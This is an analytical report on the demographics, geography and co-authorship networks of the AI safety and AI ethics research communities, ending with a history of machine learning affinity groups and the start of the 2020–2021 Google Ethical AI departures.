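### Machine learning: where authors trained and where they work

Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* has the best recent figures on mainstream machine learning. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 and uses the career histories they entered on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026). Of 25,677 authors, 10,280 had a complete history. The more detailed figures in the table come from Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026).

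| Country or region | Took first degree there | Work there |
|---|---|---|
| China | 57.4% | 40.6% |
| United States | 13.3% | 34.2% |
| Europe | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| South Korea | 5.7% | 4.7% |

In 2022, 46% of the authors worked in the US and 27% in China. Another 3% worked in the UK, which the study counts separately from the rest of Europe.

Many of the researchers who work in the US studied in China first. Of the 5,903 authors with a Chinese first degree, 21.2%, or about 1,250, worked in the US, where they made up 36% of the 3,514 authors. About 2,300 of the 3,514 had come from abroad, including those from China. That leaves about 1,210 (35%) with an American first degree, slightly fewer than the number with a Chinese one.

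The share of Chinese graduates who worked in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, which the study attributes to a booming domestic industry and tighter American visa rules. Historically, though, about 90% of Chinese researchers who moved to the US for a PhD stayed long term, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The shift since 2022 is too large to be chance, but a change of method may have exaggerated it. The 2022 study used a smaller random sample, while the 2025 study included everyone with a complete history, which may favor countries where people fill in their histories more carefully. A separate analysis by *The Economist*, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, makes the result more credible. It put about 37% of top researchers in China and found that half of those presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers there, up from 29% in 2019.

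Broader definitions of AI talent change which countries lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts both researchers and developers, still puts the US first, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. *Talent In, Talent Out*, by interface, uses online professional profiles and finds that the US and India have the most AI workers. These profiles probably undercount AI workers in China, where few people use Western networking sites. Conference authors are the better group to compare with safety and ethics researchers, because most developers don't publish.

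Machine learning also has different hubs from AI safety. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) identifies Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the places that increasingly shape the research at NeurIPS. Of these, only San Francisco is also a hub for AI safety. Safety organisations seem to have settled near their funders and the American companies whose models worry them, rather than where machine learning researchers are most common.

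### Why China looks small in safety and ethics

The 2025 count of AI safety staff includes 45 people at Chinese organisations, about 4% of the total. Ten are in Yaodong Yang's research group at Peking University, and the rest work at four organisations concerned mainly with governance. China's share of NeurIPS authors is ten times its share of AI safety staff.

Some of this gap comes from how people count. The list omits Chinese groups that use the safety label, including one in Beijing with "AI safety and superalignment" in its web address. Chinese safety work may also be less concentrated in organisations with their own staff, which would make it harder to find. The list counts 10 people at the China AI Safety and Development Association, but *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes it as a network of existing institutions, with no staff and almost no budget. Its members work at universities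 and institutes that a search for safety organisations can easily miss.

Differences in language also make Chinese safety work harder to identify. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator may describe a paper on keeping a model under control as a paper on security. A Chinese team might use the term "content security" for testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, while a team in London would call the same test a safety evaluation. Chinese officials and scholars also often discuss fairness, privacy and loss of control together as AI governance, which leaves outsiders unsure whether to classify the work as ethics, safety or neither.

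Databases can leave out work published only in Chinese. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which omitted such work, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, of which 40% had American authors, 19% European and 12% Chinese. ETO's definition of safety included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so these figures cover parts of both communities. The figures also depend on how safety is defined. A later ETO count, mentioned earlier, found many more articles and put the American share at 21%.

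But undercounting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For China to have 41% of AI safety staff, the 2025 list would need to have missed about 700 people there and nobody elsewhere. ETO also found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research overall, even though it excluded articles published only in Chinese from both counts. Among the most cited tenth of safety articles, China's share rose to 20%, compared with 58% for the US.

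A real shortage could have several plausible causes. AI safety grew through English-language forums and American donors, neither of which had much reach in Chinese universities. Fairness research took many of its problems from American law and racial history, and some of its best-known work criticises police and government systems, which is riskier in China. This explanation would fit what Shrestha and colleagues found: Chinese authors are much rarer in general fairness research than in work on bias in language models and recommender systems. Chinese researchers seem to be scarcest where the work is most tied to foreign law and politics. None of these studies tested the causes directly.

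### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

Researchers in these regions are scarce in all three communities. Hardly any of the machine learning authors whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed were from Africa. Among NeurIPS 2025 authors, 4% took their first degree in India, down from 6.2% in 2022, and no Indian institution made the study's top 30. India has a huge AI workforce by interface's measure, so the shortage is specifically of people who publish at the leading conferences.

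In Africa, the largest efforts began in machine learning. The Deep Learning Indaba, which first met in Johannesburg in 2017, brings together students and researchers from across the continent each year. Masakhane is a network of mostly African researchers who build datasets and translation systems for African languages. Most of its papers are on mainstream machine learning topics, but its members are also trying to correct an unequal distribution of technology, a central concern of AI ethics. A count of ethics papers could therefore miss them.

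AI safety has a smaller presence there. ILINA, based in Nairobi, trains Africans for research on AI safety and governance. It is missing from the 2025 staff count, which lists no organisation based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. People in low- and middle-income countries were a small group in the larger survey of EAs, but a bigger one than the list of organisations would suggest. They made up about 7% of respondents, and roughly half of them lived in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

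Latin America has a similar mix. Khipu, a machine learning meeting that began in Montevideo in 2019, plays much the same role as the Indaba. Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group founded in Chile, studies how governments in the region use AI, and a group in Buenos Aires introduces students to AI safety. In South Asia, Digital Futures Lab in Goa works on AI's social effects, and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras studies topics in both safety and ethics.

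The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, made these regions more prominent in international discussions. It was the first summit in its series to take place in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia. The series began in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which concentrated on dangers from the most advanced models. In New Delhi, "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, which also included social inclusion and wider access to computing power.

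That agenda gave more room to the concerns of AI ethics and of governments that want a share of AI's benefits. It also gave Indian safety researchers an official audience. The Indian government had already announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, set up as a network of universities and other partners rather than a single large office. Like the Chinese association, such a network could support a lot of research and still add almost nothing to a count of safety staff.

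## Who writes papers with whom

AI safety and AI ethics can recruit different people and still work together closely, and co-authorship is the most direct public record of whether they do. Roytburg and Miller used it for the first large study of the safety–ethics divide. They found that 83.1% of the ties between co-authors are within one field, and that a few well-connected people provide most of the links between the two.

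Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people, and McPherson (2001) describes it in marriage, friendship and work. In co-authorship data, homophily usually means the share of ties within one group. A high share isn't remarkable by itself, because some ties would fall within a group even if people chose their co-authors at random.

### Homophily among six authors

In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cai work on safety, while Dee, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Each trio has written a paper together, which creates three ties per trio. Cai and Dee have also written a paper together, which adds a seventh tie. Six of the seven ties are within one field, so homophily is 6/7, or 86%.

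To find out what would happen by chance, a researcher can keep the seven ties fixed and randomly reassign the three "safety" and three "ethics" labels among the six authors. There are only 20 ways to assign them.

| Ties inside one field | Homophily | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 7 | 86% | 2 |
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 8 |
| 2 of 7 | 29% | 10 |

The average across the 20 arrangements is 40%, less than half the real figure. But 2 of the 20 match the real network, so luck alone would produce this much homophily 10% of the time, and six authors are too few to rule luck out. With thousands of authors, there are too many arrangements to list, so researchers shuffle the labels about 1,000 times and count how often the result reaches the real figure.

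*A Simple Model for Measuring Homophily* (University at Albany, 2015) gives a shortcut for large networks. If a share p of the authors belong to one group and a share q to the other, chance alone would make 2pq of the ties cross between groups. For two equal groups, that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. Among the six authors, the exact figure is 60%, because nobody can be their own co-author, so each person has three possible partners in the other field and two in their own.

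Researchers can also keep the labels and reassign the co-authorship ties at random, while leaving each author with the same number of co-authors. This tests whether a few authors with many co-authors could produce the pattern by themselves.

### Building the real network

Roytburg and Miller took papers from twelve conferences, including the main machine learning and language-processing ones, FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). The keyword search described earlier left 11,831 papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list caught 91% of the safety papers and the ethics list 80% of the ethics papers, but their false positive rates of 41% and 56% were too high for keywords to be enough.

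Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that discarded the false matches, was more reliable. One human annotator agreed with it on 109 of 120 decisions, and another on 113. The final 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way as papers, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety, and dropped everyone with a single paper. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) were mixed.

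Overall, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same group. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. Shuffling the group labels or redrawing the ties at random almost never produced figures as high.

### What the 83.1% measures

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field. This can happen because a tie between fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' figures. Among the six invented authors, each trio has three ties inside its field and one outside, between Cai and Dee. Each field's homophily is therefore 75%, but six of the seven ties are inside a field, so the overall figure is 86%. Ties between two mixed authors, which count as ties inside a field, may also contribute, but the example has no mixed authors.

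The same arithmetic fits the real data. For every tie between the fields, let there be s ties inside safety and e ties inside ethics. Then:

- s/(s + 1) = 0.735, so s = 2.77
- e/(e + 1) = 0.682, so e = 2.14
- (s + e)/(s + e + 1) = 4.92/5.92 = 83.1%

This calculation also reproduces the overall figures that Roytburg and Miller give after removing 100, 200, 300 and 400 of the best-connected authors, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. For these figures, they evidently sorted every author into one of two sides, with no third category for mixed authors.

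Roytburg and Miller describe the co-authorship ties in their homophily figure as connecting authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But by their definitions, a pure safety author has no papers with an ethics keyword and a pure ethics author has none with a safety keyword, so the two can't have written a paper together. If only pure authors counted, no tie would cross fields and homophily would be 100%.

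At least some mixed authors must therefore have been counted on one side, probably the one they matched more keywords for. Roytburg and Miller don't state the rule for assigning them in either the December 2025 preprint or the version published in July 2026, but their code and data are now public, so someone could check. A safer reading of the result is that about five in six ties connect people who lean the same way.

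Only 16.9% of co-authorship ties cross between AI safety and AI ethics, far fewer than chance would produce. The published percentages imply that safety authors hold about 55% of the ends of all ties and ethics authors 45%. If ties formed at random, about 49% would cross (by the 2pq formula).

Part of this gap comes from the method, which uses the same papers to label authors and to count the ties between them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, regardless of who wrote it. Two people write one paper together, and each writes one more with somebody else. Anyone with one paper of each kind is assigned a side by another coin toss. These two people will land on the same side 62.5% of the time, because the shared paper is half of each person's record. Shuffling the labels among authors breaks that link and gives about 50%, so a researcher would find homophily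 even though nobody had any preference. One remedy would be to label authors by their papers from 2020 to 2022 and count only the ties they formed later.

Roytburg and Miller's other network mostly avoids this problem. It links papers that share an author, and labels each paper only by its own keywords. In this network, 71.2% of ties joined papers in the same field (homophily) and 28.8% crossed between fields, compared with about 48% expected by chance. More than half of the ties involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. Prolific authors dominate this count, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 ties, but it suggests that the separation is real, though much weaker than the headline figure indicates.

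### Steps and bridges

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate pairs of authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who have a co-author in common are two steps apart. The table shows the share of pairs linked within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
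| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be linked within five steps, so the real figure of 16.9% is about a fifth lower than chance. (It matches the share of ties that cross between the fields only by coincidence.)

Within five co-authorship steps, an ethics author is more likely to be linked to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected to each other as well as separate from safety researchers, perhaps because many work in small teams. By seven steps, the gap between ethics–safety pairs and the average for same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

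These distances are probably too long, because the network contains only papers on safety or ethics. Two people whose only joint paper was on machine translation would have no direct link in it.

The claim that a few people hold the fields together is weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract credits this to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.)

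| Share of shortest paths | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths, because people with many co-authors are on most of the short paths between any two groups. Only about five percentage points of the 58% are therefore specific to safety and ethics.

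Roytburg and Miller also call the links extremely fragile, because the top 1%'s share of paths falls to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors. The share also falls to zero in both comparison networks, probably because those 100 include the 46 or so people in the top 1%.

Changes in homophily are better evidence that bridging authors are important. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing the top 400 raises it to 90.7%. The best-connected people therefore cross between the fields more than their colleagues do. But 400 people are not a small group, since they make up almost 9% of the network.

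### Subjects or communities

The network sorts people by keywords in their abstracts, and some of these keywords sort them badly. The safety list includes "explainability", a long-standing subject at FAccT, and very general words such as "testing" and "validation". It also includes "AI transparency", while the ethics list has "transparency", so a paper that uses the longer phrase probably counts as mixed.

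Other safety keywords, such as "prompt injection" and "distributional shift", also match security and robustness research by people who may have no connection to the AI safety community. The conference-paper tracker described earlier found ties to safety organisations, programmes or funders in only about a third of safety papers from 2019 to 2025. The ethics side has a similar problem. Of the 6,442 papers, 1,349 came from FAccT and AIES, so at least 54% of the 2,959 pure ethics papers came from other conferences.

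So the 83.1% measures a separation between two subjects, mostly within machine learning and language research. The people who attack each other in public are a small part of it. Safety nonprofit staff and FAccT regulars may well write together less often than the network suggests, but nobody has measured this.

It is also unclear whether 83.1% is unusual. People write papers with others who work on the same thing, so any two subjects will show some homophily. Shuffled labels show what would happen if subject made no difference, and that baseline is very easy to exceed. Comparing the figure with that for two ordinary subjects at the same conferences, such as translation and speech recognition, would be more useful.

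*What holds AI safety together?*, a project by social science PhD students at Columbia University, covers 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and adding others from forums and experts' reading lists, because they feared that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to one connected network. University researchers and people with several affiliations are especially prominent among those who connect the others, while the big AI companies are more insular.

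This is closer to the community that critics of AI safety have in mind. But the reading lists favour people the community already recognises, and a commenter pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The project also has no ethics papers, so it can't measure the divide. Adding 200 ethics papers chosen in the same way would make it a much better test than one based on keywords.

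### Gender, race and country

If researchers prefer co-authors who resemble them, differences in who works in each field could keep the fields apart. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, tested for this preference among American computer science faculty. They listed 5,670 professors in 178 departments and inferred their gender and race from names and photographs. The inferences matched the answers of 820 professors who reported their own gender and race in 98% of cases for gender and 92% for race.

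Barnes and colleagues then shuffled the labels 1,000 times. Neither men nor women wrote with their own gender significantly more often than expected by chance. White, East Asian, Indian, and Middle Eastern and North African professors wrote with people of the same race more often than expected by chance. They found no such preference among Black, Latino and Southeast Asian professors, though those groups may be too small for the test to detect one.

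Even a very strong preference for co-authors of the same gender would do little to separate safety from ethics. Suppose the two fields are the same size, and women make up 10% of safety and 32% of ethics, roughly the most unequal figures in the surveys and author records. If people wrote only with others of their own gender but otherwise chose co-authors at random, about 54% of co-author ties would stay inside one field, compared with 50% if gender made no difference.

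Country could matter slightly more. If 30% of safety authors and 1% of ethics authors worked in China, and nobody in China wrote with anyone outside it, the figure would be 58%. The 30% is hypothetical, but keyword-based safety research draws on conferences where Chinese authors are common. No similar calculation is possible for race, because nobody has published the racial make-up of AI safety researchers.

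These figures are far below both 83% and the 71% in the network of papers, so a preference for similar co-authors explains very little of the separation. The makeup of each field could still matter indirectly, by influencing which subject people choose before they look for co-authors.

Causation can also run the other way, with a researcher's subject affecting the gender of their co-authors. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) reports that even if everyone ignored gender, same-gender co-authorship would be more common than the overall share of women predicts, because that share differs between fields. If two fields of equal size have 10% and 50% women, and people choose co-authors at random within their own field, 66% of pairs will be of the same gender. Someone who pooled the two fields would expect only 58%, and might wrongly conclude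 that researchers prefer co-authors of their own gender.

### Ethics and mainstream machine learning

The best figures on the overlap between AI ethics and the mainstream still come from Acuna and Liang. Between 2018 and 2020, 0.92% of authors at the ten computer science conferences they studied also published at FAccT or AIES, while 25% of authors at those two ethics conferences also published at the computer science ones.

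The 0.92% of computer science authors and the 25% of ethics authors are the same people, those who published at both kinds of conference. If there were 250 of them, there would be 1,000 ethics authors and about 27,000 computer science authors. Even if all 1,000 ethics authors were among those 27,000, they would make up only 3.7% of the group. So the 0.92% mostly reflects how small the ethics conferences were, and the 25% is a better measure of how closely ethics authors were tied to the mainstream.

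The true overlap was probably higher than 25%, because the ten conferences did not include ICLR or many smaller ones, and three years is a short time to publish at both. There is no equivalent figure for AI safety, but most of its conference papers appear at mainstream conferences, so nearly all of their authors would count as crossing over.

### Shared subjects and people who work on both

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped the subjects of safety and ethics papers, but not who wrote them. One of them read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in their collection and gave each paper up to three categories from detailed lists of risks and remedies. Both literatures dealt with unreliable benchmarks, opaque models, weak governance, misuse, and models that fail when their data change. Affected people often took part in the research for ethics papers, but almost never in the research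 for safety papers. Only the safety papers studied how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. The two literatures have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Both fields now also write more about chatbots, which could make their papers more similar too.

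If the fields increasingly share subjects but still share few co-authors, Roytburg and Miller may be right that the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual. But two papers in the same category can address different questions. An ethics paper on explanations might study whether a rejected loan applicant can use one to appeal, while a safety paper might trace a computation inside the model. Their authors might have little reason to work together, even without social barriers.

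Some well-known researchers publish in both safety and ethics. Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, also co-wrote an article on regulation that Roytburg and Miller cite as ethics work on accountability. Deborah Raji, known for auditing facial recognition systems, co-wrote the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. That report has dozens of authors, so it is only weak evidence of close collaboration, and Roytburg and Miller complain that it largely neglects bias and fairness.

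Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has written about both algorithmic injustice and existential risk. She and Gyevnár see the divide partly as a contest for attention and funding. They think well-researched confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but hasty attacks in blog posts and on social media alienate newcomers and crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views. They ask whether researchers could treat today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control as points on one scale, since both involve unequal power and a loss of human agency. They accept that some disagreements will remain, and that the two fields will need a way to settle them when their policy recommendations are incompatible.

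## Affinity groups in machine learning

Affinity groups that meet alongside the big conferences also tie AI ethics to mainstream machine learning, in ways that don't appear in co-authorship records. The four best known are Women in Machine Learning (WiML), Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Queer in AI. Several of their founders became prominent in AI ethics, but the groups exist mainly to help people enter machine learning and stay in it, whatever their research topic.

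### How the groups began

Women in Machine Learning (WiML) started in a shared room at the 2005 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS). Hanna Wallach, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Lisa Wainer and Angela Yu were excited that four female students were there. According to WiML, they tried to list all the women they knew of in machine learning and got to ten. Wallach, Vaughan and Wainer then organised a workshop in 2006, alongside a conference for women in computing. Attendance was 100 according to Microsoft's *Finding a community*, and 60 according to *Amy Greenwald Delivers Opening Remarks At Women In Machine Learning Workshop's Tenth Anniversary* (Polhemus, 2015). By either count, the field had many more women than the founders had known about.

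Black in AI also began with a count. At NeurIPS 2016, Timnit Gebru counted six Black people, including herself. Total attendance was 5,500 according to Black in AI and 8,500 according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*. Six people would be about 0.1% of either figure, though anyone counting by eye in a crowd that size would probably miss some. Gebru and Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, founded the group in 2017.

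Laura Montoya founded LatinX in AI, whose workshop has been part of NeurIPS since 2018. Queer in AI grew out of an informal meetup at NeurIPS 2017. William Agnew, Raphael Gontijo Lopes and Eva Breznik founded it as an organisation the next year, according to *The AI Index 2021 Report*.

| Group | First workshop | Size over time |
|---|---|---|
| WiML | 2006 | 60–100 at the first workshop, 265 registered in 2015, about 925 online in 2020 |
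| Black in AI | 2017 | About 3,000 members and allies in 2020, later over 6,000 |
| LatinX in AI | 2018 | No membership figure |
| Queer in AI | 2018 | Over 500 members in 2021, about 870 by early 2023 |

The WiML figures are for attendance at one event, while the others include everyone who has joined a community, so the table can't show which group is largest. Some of the growth reflects the growth of machine learning. From 2016 to 2019, WiML's workshop attracted about a tenth as many people as NeurIPS itself.

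### Workshops, grants and conference rules

A typical workshop lasts a day and combines research talks, posters and mentoring. The groups also try to remove practical obstacles. WiML writes letters to support visa applications, and Black in AI has paid for researchers to travel to NeurIPS. It has also obtained more than 700 waivers of graduate application fees and supported more than 900 students through a programme on applying to graduate school.

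*Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the group's own organisers, is the most detailed account of any of these groups. Queer in AI had a president and officers for its first two years, then dropped these roles because no small group could represent such a varied community. Members now organise events mostly in public Slack channels, where anyone can join in. This makes it easy to start a project, but newcomers can find the activity hard to follow. Of the organisers surveyed, 70% said they lacked time for the work.

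Applying to American graduate schools can cost over $1,000 in fees and tests. Queer in AI gave 160 applicants a total of about $128,000 between 2020 and early 2023, or roughly $800 each. Most of the 46 recipients who gave feedback said the money let them apply to more programmes, about six more on average. The case study doesn't report how many of the 160 won a place.

The group's surveys have similar limits. Its 2021–22 survey had 252 respondents, of whom 74% said a lack of role models had been an obstacle in their careers. Respondents' average rating of how welcome they felt was 3.38 out of 5 for AI conferences and 4.16 for Queer in AI's own workshops. Queer in AI posted the survey on its website and sent it to members and people who came to its events, so people who had disliked the workshops were less likely to see it.

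Earlier results also don't show a trend, because the figures measure different things. In 2020, more than 40% of respondents reported discrimination or harassment at work or school. In 2021, 67% reported at least one "safety incident", a category that included jokes and being stared at.

Queer in AI's best-documented effects are on conference rules. It helped persuade NeurIPS, ICML and two language conferences to revise their registration forms, and it pushed for policies that let transgender authors correct their names on old papers. It also built a tool that checks whether a new paper cites people under outdated names. The main association for language research now uses this tool in its publishing system. The organisers admit that few conferences have adopted their fuller guide to including queer attendees.

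Evidence on careers is much thinner. Black in AI says it has helped increase the number of Black people at major AI conferences 40-fold. Starting from six people, that would mean 240, which is believable. But NeurIPS more than doubled in size between 2016 and 2019, and some of those people would have come anyway. The group's totals are also inconsistent. Black in AI's *Research Travel Grant Program* reports 519 grantees and over $1 million, while its history page reports about 400 grantees and over $2 million. A better test would compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly won a travel grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

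### Ethics founders and technical members

The overlap with AI ethics is clearest among founders and organisers. Gebru co-wrote the 2018 study of gender-classification software and later co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Vaughan has been a programme co-chair of both NeurIPS and FAccT. Arjun Subramonian, a Queer in AI organiser, co-wrote *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, the critique of inferring gender and race from names.

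The workshops also gave ethics research a place at technical conferences. A student who came to NeurIPS with a paper on a new algorithm could hear a talk on privacy or discrimination at an affinity workshop and meet people who worked on these topics. Ovalle and colleagues consider this one of the groups' main contributions.

Most of the groups are not ethics organisations, though their founders' prominence can make them look that way. According to Microsoft, the first Black in AI workshop invited theoretical, empirical and applied work from across machine learning. The presenter had to be Black, but the paper did not have to be about race or fairness. The 2019 programme, listed in NeurIPS's *Black in AI (BAI) Affinity Workshop*, included Abeba Birhane, known for her work on AI ethics, as well as Elaine Nsoesie, who uses data to study public health, and Sara Menker, whose company analysed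 agricultural data.

Queer in AI is closer to AI ethics. It asked participants in its 2022 workshop to question the status quo in machine learning research, and it listed "corporate hegemony" among the world's problems, according to NeurIPS's *Queer in AI*. But most of the people who wrote its case study trained as computer scientists. The writers include Marc Deisenroth and Danica Sutherland, who are known for statistical machine learning, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI.

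A group can be overrepresented in ethics while most of its members work on something else. In Tint's sample, women are 34% of fairness researchers and 18% of other researchers. If fairness researchers made up 10% of a field with those proportions, every 1,000 researchers would include 34 women working on fairness and 162 working on other topics, so 83% of the women would work outside fairness. The 10% is invented, but the conclusion holds for any field in which fairness is a small specialty.

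Nobody appears to have sorted the groups' workshop papers by topic. Black in AI's 478 accepted papers would be a good place to start, though people may submit different work to an affinity workshop than to the main conference.

### Refusing Google's money

On 10 May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced that they were ending their sponsorship by Google in protest at the departures of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI team, and of April Christina Curley, a recruiter. (Widening NLP supports underrepresented groups in language research.) They argued that they had a duty to protect their members from mistreatment as well as to increase their numbers. They said they would not reconsider until Google addressed the harm, and they invited its leaders to a meeting.

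Queer in AI gave up $20,000 a year from Google, and Widening NLP gave up $15,000, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021), which cites Wired. Queer in AI could afford this because it had carried over about $131,000 from 2020, more than the $107,000 it spent in 2021.

Queer in AI still took money from another company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its accounts show $20,000 from DeepMind in both 2021 and 2022. The 2022 payment came after the group announced its refusal, though the 2021 payment might have come before. DeepMind was a separate company from Google, so the group kept to the wording of its statement, but a critic of Alphabet might see little difference. The distinction became harder to maintain in 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google's main AI research team.

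Even so, the groups still depended on technology companies. In 2022, Queer in AI received $78,000 from corporate sponsors, nearly three-quarters of its new income that year. In return, sponsors could speak briefly at events, recruit there and see the CVs of members who agreed to share them. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that this funding may call the group's independence into question, and they accuse some of the big technology companies that provide it of complicity in oppression. They say most members are students or early in their careers and can't donate much, and that few grants are available.

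It is unclear whether the refusal still stands. Queer in AI held a joint event with WiML and LatinX in AI at NeurIPS 2025, and the programme included a session called "Google Talk".

NeurIPS's *Google Talk* (2025) doesn't identify who paid for the event. Neither WiML nor LatinX in AI had joined the refusal. Black in AI still thanked its corporate sponsors in 2025, without naming them.

### Comparable groups in AI safety

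AI safety has a few similar programmes, but they are newer and appear to be much smaller. Athena, announced in 2023, offers mentoring to women who want to do alignment research. Black in AI Safety and Ethics, whose name covers both fields, runs a fellowship. Magnify Mentoring supports women and transgender and non-binary people in EA, including some who work on AI. ILINA, the Nairobi programme for African researchers, does some of the same work without being an affinity group. There are no published membership figures or surveys for these programmes to compare with Queer in AI's.

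The field began with fewer groups partly because it was small, with only about 400 full-time staff in 2022. If 10% of them were women and 3% were Black, that would be 40 women and 12 Black people, spread over several countries. These percentages are guesses, but a group for Black safety researchers would have had trouble finding enough people for a workshop.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because WiML's founders could name only ten women when they started. But they could meet at a large conference, and AI safety still has none of its own. Safety researchers who attend NeurIPS can also join the existing groups there, which reduces the need for separate ones. Fellowships such as MATS pay living costs for everyone they admit, but this doesn't help people from a small minority find each other. Early members may also have given representation a low priority, though no study has tested this.

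### Cuts and visas in 2025 and 2026

On 30 June 2025, Black in AI (BAI) announced that it would not hold a NeurIPS workshop or award travel grants that year. By then it had supported more than 600 researchers from over 40 countries, according to *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025).

The timing suggests a link with American cuts to diversity programmes, though Black in AI's leaders didn't mention them. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end such programmes, and in the spring the National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of grants, many for widening participation in science. Google and Meta also scaled back their diversity efforts. Black in AI's leaders wrote that they wanted to assess the long-term impact of their programmes and find more sustainable ones, and that they had to recognise the changing priorities of their supporters. That last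 phrase could refer to lost sponsorship.

The organisation itself has continued. The Ford Foundation's *Black in AI* records a $100,000 grant for the year to March 2026, which Ford approved before the 2024 election. Black in AI appointed a new board member in May 2026, but had not announced the workshop's return on its news page by then.

The other groups carried on. NeurIPS (2025) announced affinity events that year for women, queer, Latin American, Muslim and Indigenous researchers, and for newcomers of any background. WiML held its twentieth workshop. In May 2025, Queer in AI published *Proceedings of the Queer in AI Workshop*, edited by Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2025).

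Some groups now stress that their events are open to everyone. Yang (2026) wrote in *CFP*, the call for the 2026 Muslims in Machine Learning workshop, that there were no restrictions on authors. LatinX in AI welcomed anyone to attend in 2025 but still expected presenters to identify as Latinx. Open rules may offer some legal protection in the United States, but organisers could also choose them simply to attract more papers.

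New funding is available but limited. According to NeurIPS, the foundation behind the conference invited affinity groups to apply for grants to widen participation in AI and chose six recipients from 134 applications. LatinX in AI's 2025 workshop received $4,000 from a fund run by the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ, 2026). Black in AI's totals imply an average of about $3,300 per grantee, so $4,000 would bring roughly one person to the conference.

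When NeurIPS met in Canada in 2018 and 2019, the Canadian government refused visas to many African researchers who had planned to attend Black in AI's workshop. Visa difficulties were also one reason NeurIPS added a Mexico City site in 2025, according to webMOBI's *NeurIPS announces second physical location in Mexico City* (2025). WiML, LatinX in AI and Queer in AI held their joint event there.

A second site helps people who can't enter the United States, but it divides a small group between two cities. A student in Mexico City can't easily meet a potential supervisor in San Diego. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Paris and Atlanta, so affinity groups will have to divide their members and travel budgets among three continents.

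## The departures from Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–2021

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, eleven weeks later. The affinity groups that gave up Google's money in May 2021 were protesting its treatment of Gebru and Mitchell. Researchers in AI ethics have cited the case ever since as a warning about doing critical research inside a technology company.

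### The team

Google recruited Gebru through Black in AI. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, and Samy Bengio, one of its directors, came to the group's 2017 workshop and suggested that she work for them. She later led the Ethical AI team with Mitchell, under Bengio. By December 2020 the team had about 12 members.

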